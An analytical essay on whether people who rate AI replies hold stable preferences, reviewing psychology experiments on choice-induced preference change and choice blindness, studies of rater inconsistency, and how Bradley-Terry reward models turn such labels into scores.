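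Shen and Liu (2016) found the opposite in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*. Their students chose among products such as maple syrup and laptops, either from two options or from the same two plus a decoy. After about five minutes of other work, they chose again from the original two and a new option in the middle. Students who had seen decoys took the middle option 31 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who had seen only two options and 49 percent for a small group who had made no earlier choices. Shen and Liu suggest that comparing an option with its decoy helps people learn how much each feature matters to them. But because the original options were available again, some students may have just repeated their earlier choice. After a second experiment, with computers, Shen and Liu thought better memory for those options was unlikely to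 explain the result.

Context may still affect the choices of people who have learned their weights. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had about 200 online workers choose between small jobs that involved counting circles or squares, and then do some of the jobs they chose. After this experience, adding a third job still changed which of the other two they preferred, but in the opposite direction to the usual effects. In Tversky and Simonson's formula, experience may settle what each option is worth to a person, v, without reducing the influence of the other options, θ, to zero.

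### When noise looks like a change of heart

Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that people like things more after choosing them. In the standard experiment, a person rates many items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. If choosing causes these changes, a first answer helps create the preference behind the second.

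In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that stable preferences measured with noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman's true ratings are always 6 for Athens and 5 for Paris. When she rates a city, she gives her true rating half the time, one point more a quarter of the time, and one point less a quarter of the time. Her first ratings of the two cities will be equal a quarter of the time, either because she rated Athens a point too low or Paris a point too high. The experimenter selects these cases because they look like ties.

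She now chooses between the cities and, because her choices are noisy too, picks Athens 80 percent of the time. Her later ratings average 6 for Athens and 5 for Paris, as always. When she picks Athens, the chosen city appears to have gained a point on the rejected one. When she picks Paris, it appears to have lost a point. The average change is

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

She chose the one of the supposedly equal cities that she had liked better from the start, so her preference didn't change, even though choosing the city seems to have made her like it more.

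The calculation doesn't depend on whether the choice comes before the second rating, so Chen and Risen had some people rate paintings twice and only then choose between them. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports that the ratings moved apart just as much as when the choice came before the second rating, even though a later choice can't have changed an earlier rating.

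Chen and Risen also claimed to have proved that the bias always runs in this direction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that this is true when the first ratings are equal but false in general. For example, if the same woman happens to rate Athens 7 and Paris 5 at first, her ratings exaggerate the real difference, and the chosen city will on average appear to lose 0.6 points. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still consider the standard experiment flawed, because it can show a change when there was none.

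Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) controlled for this problem in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* One group of students rated 80 vacation destinations, chose between pairs of them and rated them again a few minutes later. In the other group, a computer made the choices, and the students chose for themselves only at the end of the study. These students also raised their ratings of the destinations they would later choose right after the computer's choices, so part of the usual effect was due to noise. The increase was larger among students who had made their own choices before rating the destinations again, and it was still there about three years later.

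That would be a surprisingly long-lasting effect for a hypothetical choice that took a few seconds, but only nine students from each group took part in the follow-up. The control may also have been too weak, because its students made their choices about three years after their first ratings. If their tastes had changed by then, those choices would reveal less about their original preferences.

### Giving people the photograph they rejected

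Researchers can get around the problem more directly by making people believe they chose something they didn't. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

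Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at once and at most 26 percent by the end of the experiment. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had made, and some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had. The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it among supermarket shoppers. The shoppers noticed no more than half the swaps, even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

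Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that a person had no preference. She may have preferred one face and forgotten which, and few people expect a researcher to swap them. The explanations are a bigger problem for anyone who asks a rater why she changed her answer, because people can give convincing reasons for an answer they never gave.

Johansson and colleagues tested whether the swaps had a lasting effect by having 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces again later in the session, this time without swaps. People picked their original choice again 93 percent of the time if it hadn't been swapped, but only 57 percent of the time if it had. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked their original choice 44 percent of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected.

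The noise that Chen and Risen describe can't explain this difference, because the experimenters swapped choices at random. A preference from before the experiment can't have produced the 93 percent on its own, or the swaps would have made no difference. Part of people's consistency must have come from what they believed they had chosen, or from holding the photograph and giving reasons for it. Some may only have wanted to appear consistent. But they also rated each face separately at the end, and rejected faces that the experimenter had passed off as chosen averaged 5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for other rejected faces. The Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences* describes a related study in which people came to like what they had chosen more, even though they hadn't known what the options were.

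In the job experiments, the changes often disappeared within minutes, while in the experiments with faces and vacations they lasted. The job experiments measured how people felt about features, such as a short commute, but the other experiments measured how people felt about the particular thing they had chosen. Perhaps a choice has a lasting effect on how much people like the chosen option but only a brief effect on how much weight they give to features. Anchoring would be a partial exception, since the first price people considered for one unpleasant sound also affected their prices for others.

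If that is right, the rater could pick A again on Thursday because she remembers liking it, even though the weight she gives tact has returned to its level before Monday. She would then be more consistent about pairs she has already judged than about new pairs that pose the same trade-off. A researcher could test this by giving some raters the boiler replies again and others a new pair, say about a noisy neighbor, in which one reply is shorter and the other more tactful by the same amounts.

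## Evidence from people who rate AI outputs

If people ever construct their preferences, they probably do so when they rate AI outputs. The replies are new to them, often deal with subjects they know little about, and usually answer someone else's question, so a rater's choice rarely affects her. The criteria are also vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who has never decided between these meanings could use different ones when asked to rate the same replies twice.

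When one reply is plainly wrong, it is much less plausible that raters construct their preference on the spot. For example, some chatbots in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated the user's message word for word. Raters can see that such a reply has failed without weighing brevity against tact.

### Judging the same replies again

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to the boiler rater's repetition. Participants favored the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. In some of the other 32 percent, they may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the rival reply. Even so, their answers seem to have been less steady than those in Jenke and King's surveys, where 23 percent changed. This is surprising because these participants did have a stake. They were judging answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves,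 and the researchers had selected replies that differed substantially.

Participants chose the same reply again 74 percent of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59 percent if they had called it "slightly better". Both random utility and Koriat's model predict a difference like this, but there were so few comparisons that it could easily be due to chance.

Raters gave much steadier answers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked them to rate how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in the opposite order, and each repeat rating was within one point of the first. One point is a wide margin on such a short scale, but the result suggests that people can judge AI text quite consistently when they don't have to decide which qualities matter more.

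### Who should get the kidney?

The most detailed data on repeated answers come from a task that didn't involve rating AI outputs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, then trained AI models to predict their answers. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize.

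On average, 6 to 20 percent of a person's answers differed from their usual one, depending on the pair. If everyone were equally consistent, 11 to 32 percent of people would change their answer from one time they were asked to the next, but some people are more consistent than others, so the true rates are probably lower. The analysis covers only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and those who kept coming back may have been unusually careful.

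People changed their answers least when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also used the pairs that weren't repeated to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then calculated how close each repeated pair was to a tie for that person. People's answers varied more when the pair was closer to a tie. The researchers take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise, but random utility models predict the same pattern.

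The result is also a problem for the strongest claim about construction, that people make up their weights afresh for every pair. If they had done so, their answers to other pairs would have been little help in predicting where they would waver. The result doesn't rule out weights that depend on the task, because everyone did the same task throughout. People also probably find it easier to apply the same weights every time to a list of eight features than to two paragraphs of prose.

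Some participants seem to have changed their minds. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (the correlation was −0.12). Random variation alone would reduce agreement by the same amount after two days as after ten. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session usually made more errors when the test session was further away in time, which also suggests that these people's preferences drifted.

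Many of the more consistent people relied more and more on a few features. They may have been working out what mattered to them, as Plott would expect, or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow changes that come from learning and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that the developer can't tell which is which from choices alone.

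Models' prediction error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable ones. This would happen whatever made the answers unstable. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

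Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people wrote messages to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

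These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies. In almost all the others, the user's message was the same but the chatbot's reply was different, so the rater may have liked one reply better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20 percent, and it appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, most of which probably also compare different replies.

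In 44 of the 65 cases, the same model had also written both replies. One person had scored a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another had given 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into non-attitudes (57 percent), constructed preferences (32 percent), measurement artifacts such as careless reading (9 percent), and one case of a genuine but unsettled preference. The categories line up closely with what the exchange was about:

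| Type of exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion, values or set tasks | 18 | 0 | 13 | 5 |

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they sorted the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange, and they had decided that nobody could have one about a greeting. So they assumed, rather than discovered, that raters lacked preferences about greetings. The scores barely differ between the two main categories, with an average gap of 37 points for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences.

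The 44 cases also can't show how common either category is, because the researchers selected them for having scores that were far apart and left out people who scored the same reply consistently. The repeats arose by chance in people's own conversations, not in planned retests, so what came before the reply may have differed. "Yes, let's change the topic" can be a good answer in one conversation and a poor one in another.

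The rater's inconsistent scores for the greeting may not show that she had no view of it. She could have thought it was perfectly fine every time but been unsure what number a fine greeting deserves. It might get 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because it is ordinary, or 10 because it contains nothing useful. People who put a price on an unpleasant sound had a similar problem choosing a dollar amount. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who scored the aesthetic quality of the same material also differed greatly in how they used the scale. One gave the lowest or highest score 10 percent of the time, and another did so 81 percent of the time.

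### When wording changes a harm rating

None of the PluriHarms pairs contained identical requests, so the dataset tests the effect of wording instead. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that one request was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. By my calculation from their percentages, the three equivalent pairs account for only about a third of the 240 inconsistencies.

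 The rest come from pairs where a careful rater should give different scores.

Even for equivalent requests, about 17 percent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. One pair consisted of two versions of a question about how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it. Twenty-two percent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same, 48 and 49. Some people rated the first version as more harmful and others the second, as we would expect from noise.

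Both prompts in the other pair were requests for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor. The first was about overriding control systems and ignoring alarms, and the second was about maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns. The first scored 80 on average and the second 65, and one person gave them 100 and 0. Symmetric noise doesn't shift an average by 15 points, so this looks like a framing effect. But a rater who knows little about reactors could think that engineers normally want to maximize power output. The wording would then have changed her belief about the danger but not her values.

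Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged content to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, and conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. For this finding, they measured consistency differently. They calculated how much a person's scores varied across all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, and divided the result by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A rater who gives five privacy requests 95 each gets a low ratio. One who gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 gets a higher ratio if her other scores are similarly spread out, even if she would repeat every score exactly a week later. She may be better at telling mild requests from serious ones. The link between this ratio and leniency is therefore weak evidence about whether people change their answers.

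Selecting raters by their ratio can still affect what a developer concludes. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Drawing the panels only from raters with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them only from raters with high ratios changed it on 11. However, nobody has shown that raters with low ratios have more genuine preferences.

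### Defending a reply they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the choice blindness procedure to AI replies. Johansson and colleagues had earlier used it with photographs of faces. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, they saw a single reply labeled as the one they had selected and had to explain why it was better. In four of these ten cases, the reply was the one they had rejected. Participants failed to point out 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

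As with the faces, people may have had a preference but missed the swap because they forgot which reply they had picked. Two short answers to the same question are harder to tell apart than photographs of faces, and Wu required the replies to differ by only about a tenth of their characters. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time, so many pairs may have been close to a tie. Nine people who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward, which suggests that some noticed and kept quiet.

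The explanations are more revealing. Wu had AI models compare each one with both replies and then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply on the screen | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

More than 60 percent of the time, people who gave specific reasons without mentioning the swap were describing the reply they had actually chosen. Many of them probably wrote from memory without rereading the text on the screen. They must have noticed something about their chosen reply and remembered it for at least a few seconds. This counts against the idea that they had picked a reply at random, but it doesn't show that they had a preference before reading the pair.

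The 21 percent who praised the rejected reply are better evidence for construction. One participant chose a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When she was then shown a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate. People can evidently argue for a reply they rejected moments earlier. A better test would be whether they then choose that reply, as people often did with the faces, but Wu leaves repeated choices to future work.

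### Reversing labels at random

Wu also tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model, using a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of replies. Wu swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs and trained two small reward models on the results. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved at about 16 percent wrong labels in one model and 33 percent in the other. Yet the smaller model's accuracy in ranking pairs from a separate test set fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

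Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a share *p* of labels favor reply A and a developer reverses a random share ε of them, the new share is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − ½)

Suppose that 80 percent of labels favor A. If 30 percent of all labels are reversed at random, 62 percent still favor A. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over its rival shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. The lead vanishes only when 50 percent are reversed, because the labels are then random. Wu found that, with half the labels reversed, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies was no better than picking at random, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies increased.

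Random reversals imitate the slip model well but construction poorly, because a rater who builds her preference from whatever she notices first may favor the same feature, such as length, in many pairs. Her answers would then contain a pattern that a reward model can learn.

Wu came closer to simulating constructed preferences by reversing every label in the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller model then disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent after the same number of random reversals. But a nearly indifferent rater would go against the original label about half the time, not every time. The experiment shows that consistent errors on close pairs do much more harm than random ones, but not whether raters make such errors. The missed swaps don't show this either, because ordinary rating software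 records the choice people actually made.

### Scoring one reply or choosing between two

If raters weigh features differently depending on the task, they should sometimes choose one reply but give the other a higher score, as people do with bets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students score single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the same replies in pairs, with the option of no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

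The two methods gave the same result 60 percent of the time. In another 28 percent of cases, a student was neutral by one method and favored a reply by the other. Only 12 percent were outright reversals. But a student agreed with herself across methods hardly more often than two different students agreed using the same method, which was 59 percent of the time for choices and 54 percent for scores. The gap was somewhat larger on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and counts near misses, at 0.50 for the same student across methods and about 0.40 for different students using the same method.

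Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure different things. That could be right, but the students never repeated either task, so it isn't clear how often they would have contradicted themselves using the same method twice. If they would have reversed 12 percent of their choices on a repeat of the same task, noise could explain all the reversals. The lack of repetition also weakens another finding, that the pairs students disagreed about most in one format were mostly not the ones they disagreed about most in the other. Large disagreements that arise by chance wouldn't recur on the same pairs even if the format stayed the same.

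An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), found that scoring replies side by side and scoring them one at a time gave conflicting results in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Its explanation is that people look at different qualities when they have something to compare a reply with. The finding fits task-dependent weights well, but it also fits Simonson's simpler idea that people find absolute judgments hard and do better with comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts agreed more with one another when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them one at a time, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for AI replies.

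### Changing the question or the rater's frame of mind

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people answered when they compared two examples of an AI system's behavior. One version encouraged them to judge the rewards collected in each example, and another encouraged them to judge how far the behavior fell short of the best possible. Their preferences moved in the intended direction, but the effect was fairly small. Someone with stable preferences could react the same way, because the two versions ask about different things.

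*Activating the Annotator* (2026) gave 60 people a procedure meant to draw out their own experience before they rated harmful content, and had 44 others rate it without the procedure. The first group gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 compared with 2.78. Zaller and Feldman would expect this, because people who have just thought about their own lives have different considerations in mind. But the procedure may also have helped people notice harms they already cared about but would otherwise have missed. Ratings in the first group also varied more between people, so the procedure didn't simply push everyone toward the same answer.

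Both experiments compared different groups of people, so they can show that a change in the question or setting moves the average answer, but not whether it reverses a particular rater's usual preference.

### The missing experiment

To find that out, researchers would need to have the same raters judge the same pairs at least twice in each of two settings. Suppose a rater picks A with probability *p* when she chooses between the replies, and gives A the higher score with probability *q* when she scores them. Leaving ties aside, she contradicts herself 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time when she chooses twice and 2*q*(1 − *q*) of the time when she scores twice. If she does one of each, she contradicts herself more often than the average of these two rates, by exactly

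(*p* − *q*)²

For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4, she contradicts herself 32 percent of the time between two choices, 48 percent between two rounds of scoring, and 56 percent between a choice and a score. The last rate is 16 points above the 40 percent average of the first two, and that difference is the effect of changing the method. If her answers varied only because of noise, and the noise affected both methods equally, changing the method would not add contradictions.

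None of the experiments on raters has all the parts of this design. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used one method, and Dsouza and Kovatchev used two methods without a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar design for important datasets, in which raters would judge 20 to 30 percent of the items again after a week or two and see some items in two wordings, in sessions days apart. They estimate that this would raise the cost of collecting the data by at least half.

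The experiment would have to be large, because a moderate change from 0.8 to 0.6 produces only four extra contradictions per hundred. Raters would also need an option to say they have no view. To learn whether raters had relevant preferences beforehand, researchers could first estimate the raters' weights from other replies, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney patients, and then check whether those weights predict the answers in both settings.

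## What a reward model learns if raters had no preference beforehand

Developers haven't waited for that experiment. They already turn raters' choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score *r* and predicts that a rater picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the random utility formula with *s*, the size of the noise, set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

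To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the choices that raters made become as probable as possible. If a share *p* of the labels on a pair favors A, and the model can fit that pair exactly, the best gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this quantity the log-odds. When 70 percent of labels favor A, the gap is 0.85. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that computes scores from the text, so it can't fit every pair exactly. It also applies what it has learned to replies that nobody has rated.

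### What the formula assumes

The formula gives each reply a single score, which has to combine everything good or bad about the reply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that a single scale can't represent incomplete preferences. If raters split evenly between two replies, the replies get equal scores, whether the raters thought they were equally good or couldn't compare them.

The score also doesn't change with the layout of the rating form, what the rater has just read or which other replies are in the data, although it can depend on the user's question.

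Finally, the formula treats the random part of each choice as independent of the others, as if each label were a separate toss of the same weighted coin. It calculates how much better A is from how often raters pick it. Some forms ask raters how strongly they prefer a reply, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these answers to a win or loss before training. If 70 percent of raters slightly prefer A and 30 percent strongly prefer B, A still gets the higher score.

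### One score gap, three meanings

Ruth, the invented rater with a stable preference, values A 0.85 points more than B and picks it 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on enough of her labels would recover that 0.85 as the gap between its scores for A and B. The gap estimates a preference she had before anyone asked, measured relative to the noise in her choices. If her choices became twice as noisy, the gap would halve, even though her preference had not changed.

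Joan has no ranking and goes with the first consideration that comes to mind. She also picks A 70 percent of the time, so her labels produce the same gap of 0.85. In her case, the gap summarizes how she tends to judge these replies in this setting. It may predict her next answer on the same form very well but predict her answers elsewhere poorly.

A third rater could have no view at all and click on the left-hand reply 70 percent of the time. If A is always on the left, her labels also give a gap of 0.85, which reflects only her clicking habit. Developers can cancel that habit by randomizing the sides, which shrinks the gap to zero. Randomizing doesn't help if people without a view tend to pick the longer reply, because a reply is the same length on either side. The reward model would then learn to favor length.

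Developers usually test whether a reward model predicts labels they held back from training. Models trained on each of the three raters' labels would pass this test equally well if the held-back labels came from the same form.

### How the setting can pick the winner

Suppose that A is also more accurate about tenancy law than B, and B is warmer. Each rater sees one of two forms, which differ only in whether accuracy or warmth is listed first among the things to consider. Raters pick A 70 percent of the time on the accuracy-first form and 40 percent of the time on the warmth-first form. The log-odds of picking A are 0.85 and −0.41, respectively.

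A developer who doesn't record which form each rater saw has to fit one reward gap between A and B to all the labels. If 80 percent of the labels come from the accuracy-first form, A wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent if only 20 percent do.

| Labels from the accuracy-first form | Labels favoring A | Score gap | How often the chatbot writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
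| 100% | 70% | 0.85 | Over 99% |
| 80% | 64% | 0.58 | Over 99% |
| 33% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

The last column shows what could happen when the developer trains a chatbot on these scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual method, which rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes β is 0.1 and the chatbot wrote each reply equally often before training. Training then makes the chatbot strongly favor a reply that only a small majority of raters chose.

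More labels don't help with this problem. With the 80/20 mix, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about 0.45 to 0.70 for 1,000 independent labels and 0.56 to 0.59 for 100,000. The developer becomes more certain of the gap, but the mix of forms determines its value. With the 20/80 mix, the developer would become just as certain that B is better.

The intervals may also be too narrow, because labels from the same session aren't independent if something brings accuracy or warmth to mind for the whole session. If the 1,000 labels came from ten sessions of 100, and each session had an 80 percent chance of bringing accuracy to mind rather than warmth, the uncertainty about A's share would be nearly three times as large as the formula implies.

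Real settings are rarely as easy to identify as two versions of a form. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers typically have the prompt, the replies and the label, and often the time of the rating. They could use the time to find out whether answers change late in a shift, but not which considerations raters had in mind.

Having more than two replies adds another complication. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

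The rule can rank a reply first even though most raters prefer another. Suppose 60 percent of labels come from a setting where raters always rank A first, B second and a new reply, F, third. The other 40 percent come from a setting where they always rank B first, F second and A third. Raters then pick A over B 60 percent of the time, A over F 60 percent of the time, and B over F every time. If every pair appears equally often, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 points higher than A and wrongly predicts that raters will pick B over A 58 percent of the time. Without F in the data, A would have had the higher score.

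The mix of forms matters little when one reply is clearly better. If raters pick A over C 97 percent of the time on one form and 90 percent on the other, A wins with any mix. The mix decides the winner only when the majority choice changes from one form to the other, which is also when raters are least likely to have had a settled preference.

### What are the raters for?

Whether a missing preference is a problem depends on why developers ask raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, they can provide evidence, or they can have authority, so that their answers count because of whom they represent.

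OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Such a rater doesn't need a preference of her own. If the designers told her to put accuracy before warmth, she should pick A on either form, and picking B is a mistake. The designers can find these mistakes by comparing her answers with their own.

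The designers may not have a preference either. They may never have considered how much warmth to give up for accuracy, and their answers could also depend on which form they see. But they are entitled to settle the question by adopting a rule, and it is clear who is responsible for that rule. Coyne thinks extension suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks.

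Ratings can also still provide evidence about facts if raters had no preference beforehand. A rater who checks whether a reply gets tenancy law right needs to know the law, whether or not she already preferred one reply. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. A confident tone could mislead most of them in the same way, and adding raters wouldn't fix that, but a developer can find the error by looking up the law.

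Developers need raters less and less for questions with checkable answers. In mathematics, Lambert describes how they create comparisons automatically by marking a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. Raters are increasingly left with questions of taste and value, where they are more likely to construct a preference when asked.

Coyne also includes evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds a word offensive. This evidence is more vulnerable because, if the people the raters represent have no settled view about accuracy and warmth, neither 64 nor 46 percent is the share of the community that prefers A. Developers can still use each figure to predict what people would say under similar conditions, which may be enough if they want to know how users will react to a reply.

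The damage is greatest when raters are supposed to have authority. Coyne suggests giving them authority over some politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election. No single rater has such authority, but a random or representative group might, as a sort of "mini-legislature," if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. The company must also not interfere once the process is running. If the raters have no settled preference, however, whoever chooses the form can decide the result without overruling anyone. In the two-form example, the company could get either reply by changing the mix of forms, and then announce that the public had chosen it.

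People can exercise authority without having a preference beforehand. Jurors shouldn't have one about the verdict before the trial, and Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to jurors. But jurors form their view during a trial in which both sides present their case and neither controls what the jury hears. A rater who clicks on a reply after half a minute has had no such hearing. For people's preferences to carry authority, nobody with a stake in the result can be able to steer how they form them. If raters still have no opinion after reading the replies, their clicks are effectively random, and calling the result a public decision would be misleading.

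Raters often don't know whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." Coyne points out that a rater could take these words to refer to company policy, her own idea of these values or the community's.

Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality, designed for that purpose. Experts could judge accuracy, and a representative group could judge offensiveness. That would remove some of the confusion, but Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. In the boiler example, the rater may never have settled that question.

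### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Defenders of current methods could reply that the problem is an overly simple formula. Developers could add terms for each rater's carelessness, the difficulty of each pair and the setting. If they know which form each rater saw, they can estimate 0.85 for one form and −0.41 for the other, instead of a misleading average. Training methods that tolerate noisy labels can also help if the developer knows something about which labels are likely to be wrong.

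The richer model solves the statistical part of the problem, but it doesn't determine which of the two numbers the developer should use. If the differences were noise around a single preference, the developer could estimate that preference and ignore the forms. But if raters constructed a different preference on each form, there is no single underlying preference to estimate, and averaging the two numbers is a choice to give the forms equal weight.

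Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer models could fit many of the inconsistencies they found. They argue that developers should first test whether answers are valid measures of preference, because different failures need different remedies. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, fix the form if raters misunderstood it, and improve how questions are asked if raters are constructing their preferences. A single noise model treats all these answers as more or less accurate measurements of the same thing.

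They also think constructed preferences can be worth learning from. If a rater picks A in 75 percent of contexts, they write, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference for A. That seems right if the contexts resemble the ones in which people will use the chatbot. But the 75 percent depends on which contexts the researcher includes and how often each occurs, just as the 64 percent depended on the mix of forms.

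Testing raters first is good advice when developers want to know what people prefer. It is less clearly the first step when raters check facts or apply a company's rules, because those answers can be valid without expressing a preference. The tests can also mislead, since a rater who picked A by accident and stuck with it would pass a retest, while someone with deep but conflicting values might fail. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by their test results produces better reward models.

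### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target. In its account, a person judges the options by each value that matters to her, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. In the example with two forms, raters could agree that A is more accurate and B is warmer, and the forms would affect only how they weighed accuracy against warmth. A record of which reply won doesn't separate the raters' judgments from their weighing, so it is a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new case.

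The paper notes that raters rarely report what they want for themselves anyway. Developers ask them how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful, so their answers are better understood as judgments about whether the reply is a good example of its kind. On this view, the answers are data about a standard, which for a general chatbot should be what a good assistant would do. Stakeholders should negotiate and agree on that standard. For instance, people might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories and still conclude that it shouldn't write them.

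This makes a missing preference less troubling, since a rater can recognize good assistance without having wanted either reply. But a standard that only requires the chatbot to be accurate and warm doesn't rank A and B. Someone still has to weigh accuracy against warmth, and the order of a list can sway a committee too. The committee's advantage is that its members know they are making a trade-off and can argue about it, whereas a rater's click records neither the trade-off nor her reasons.

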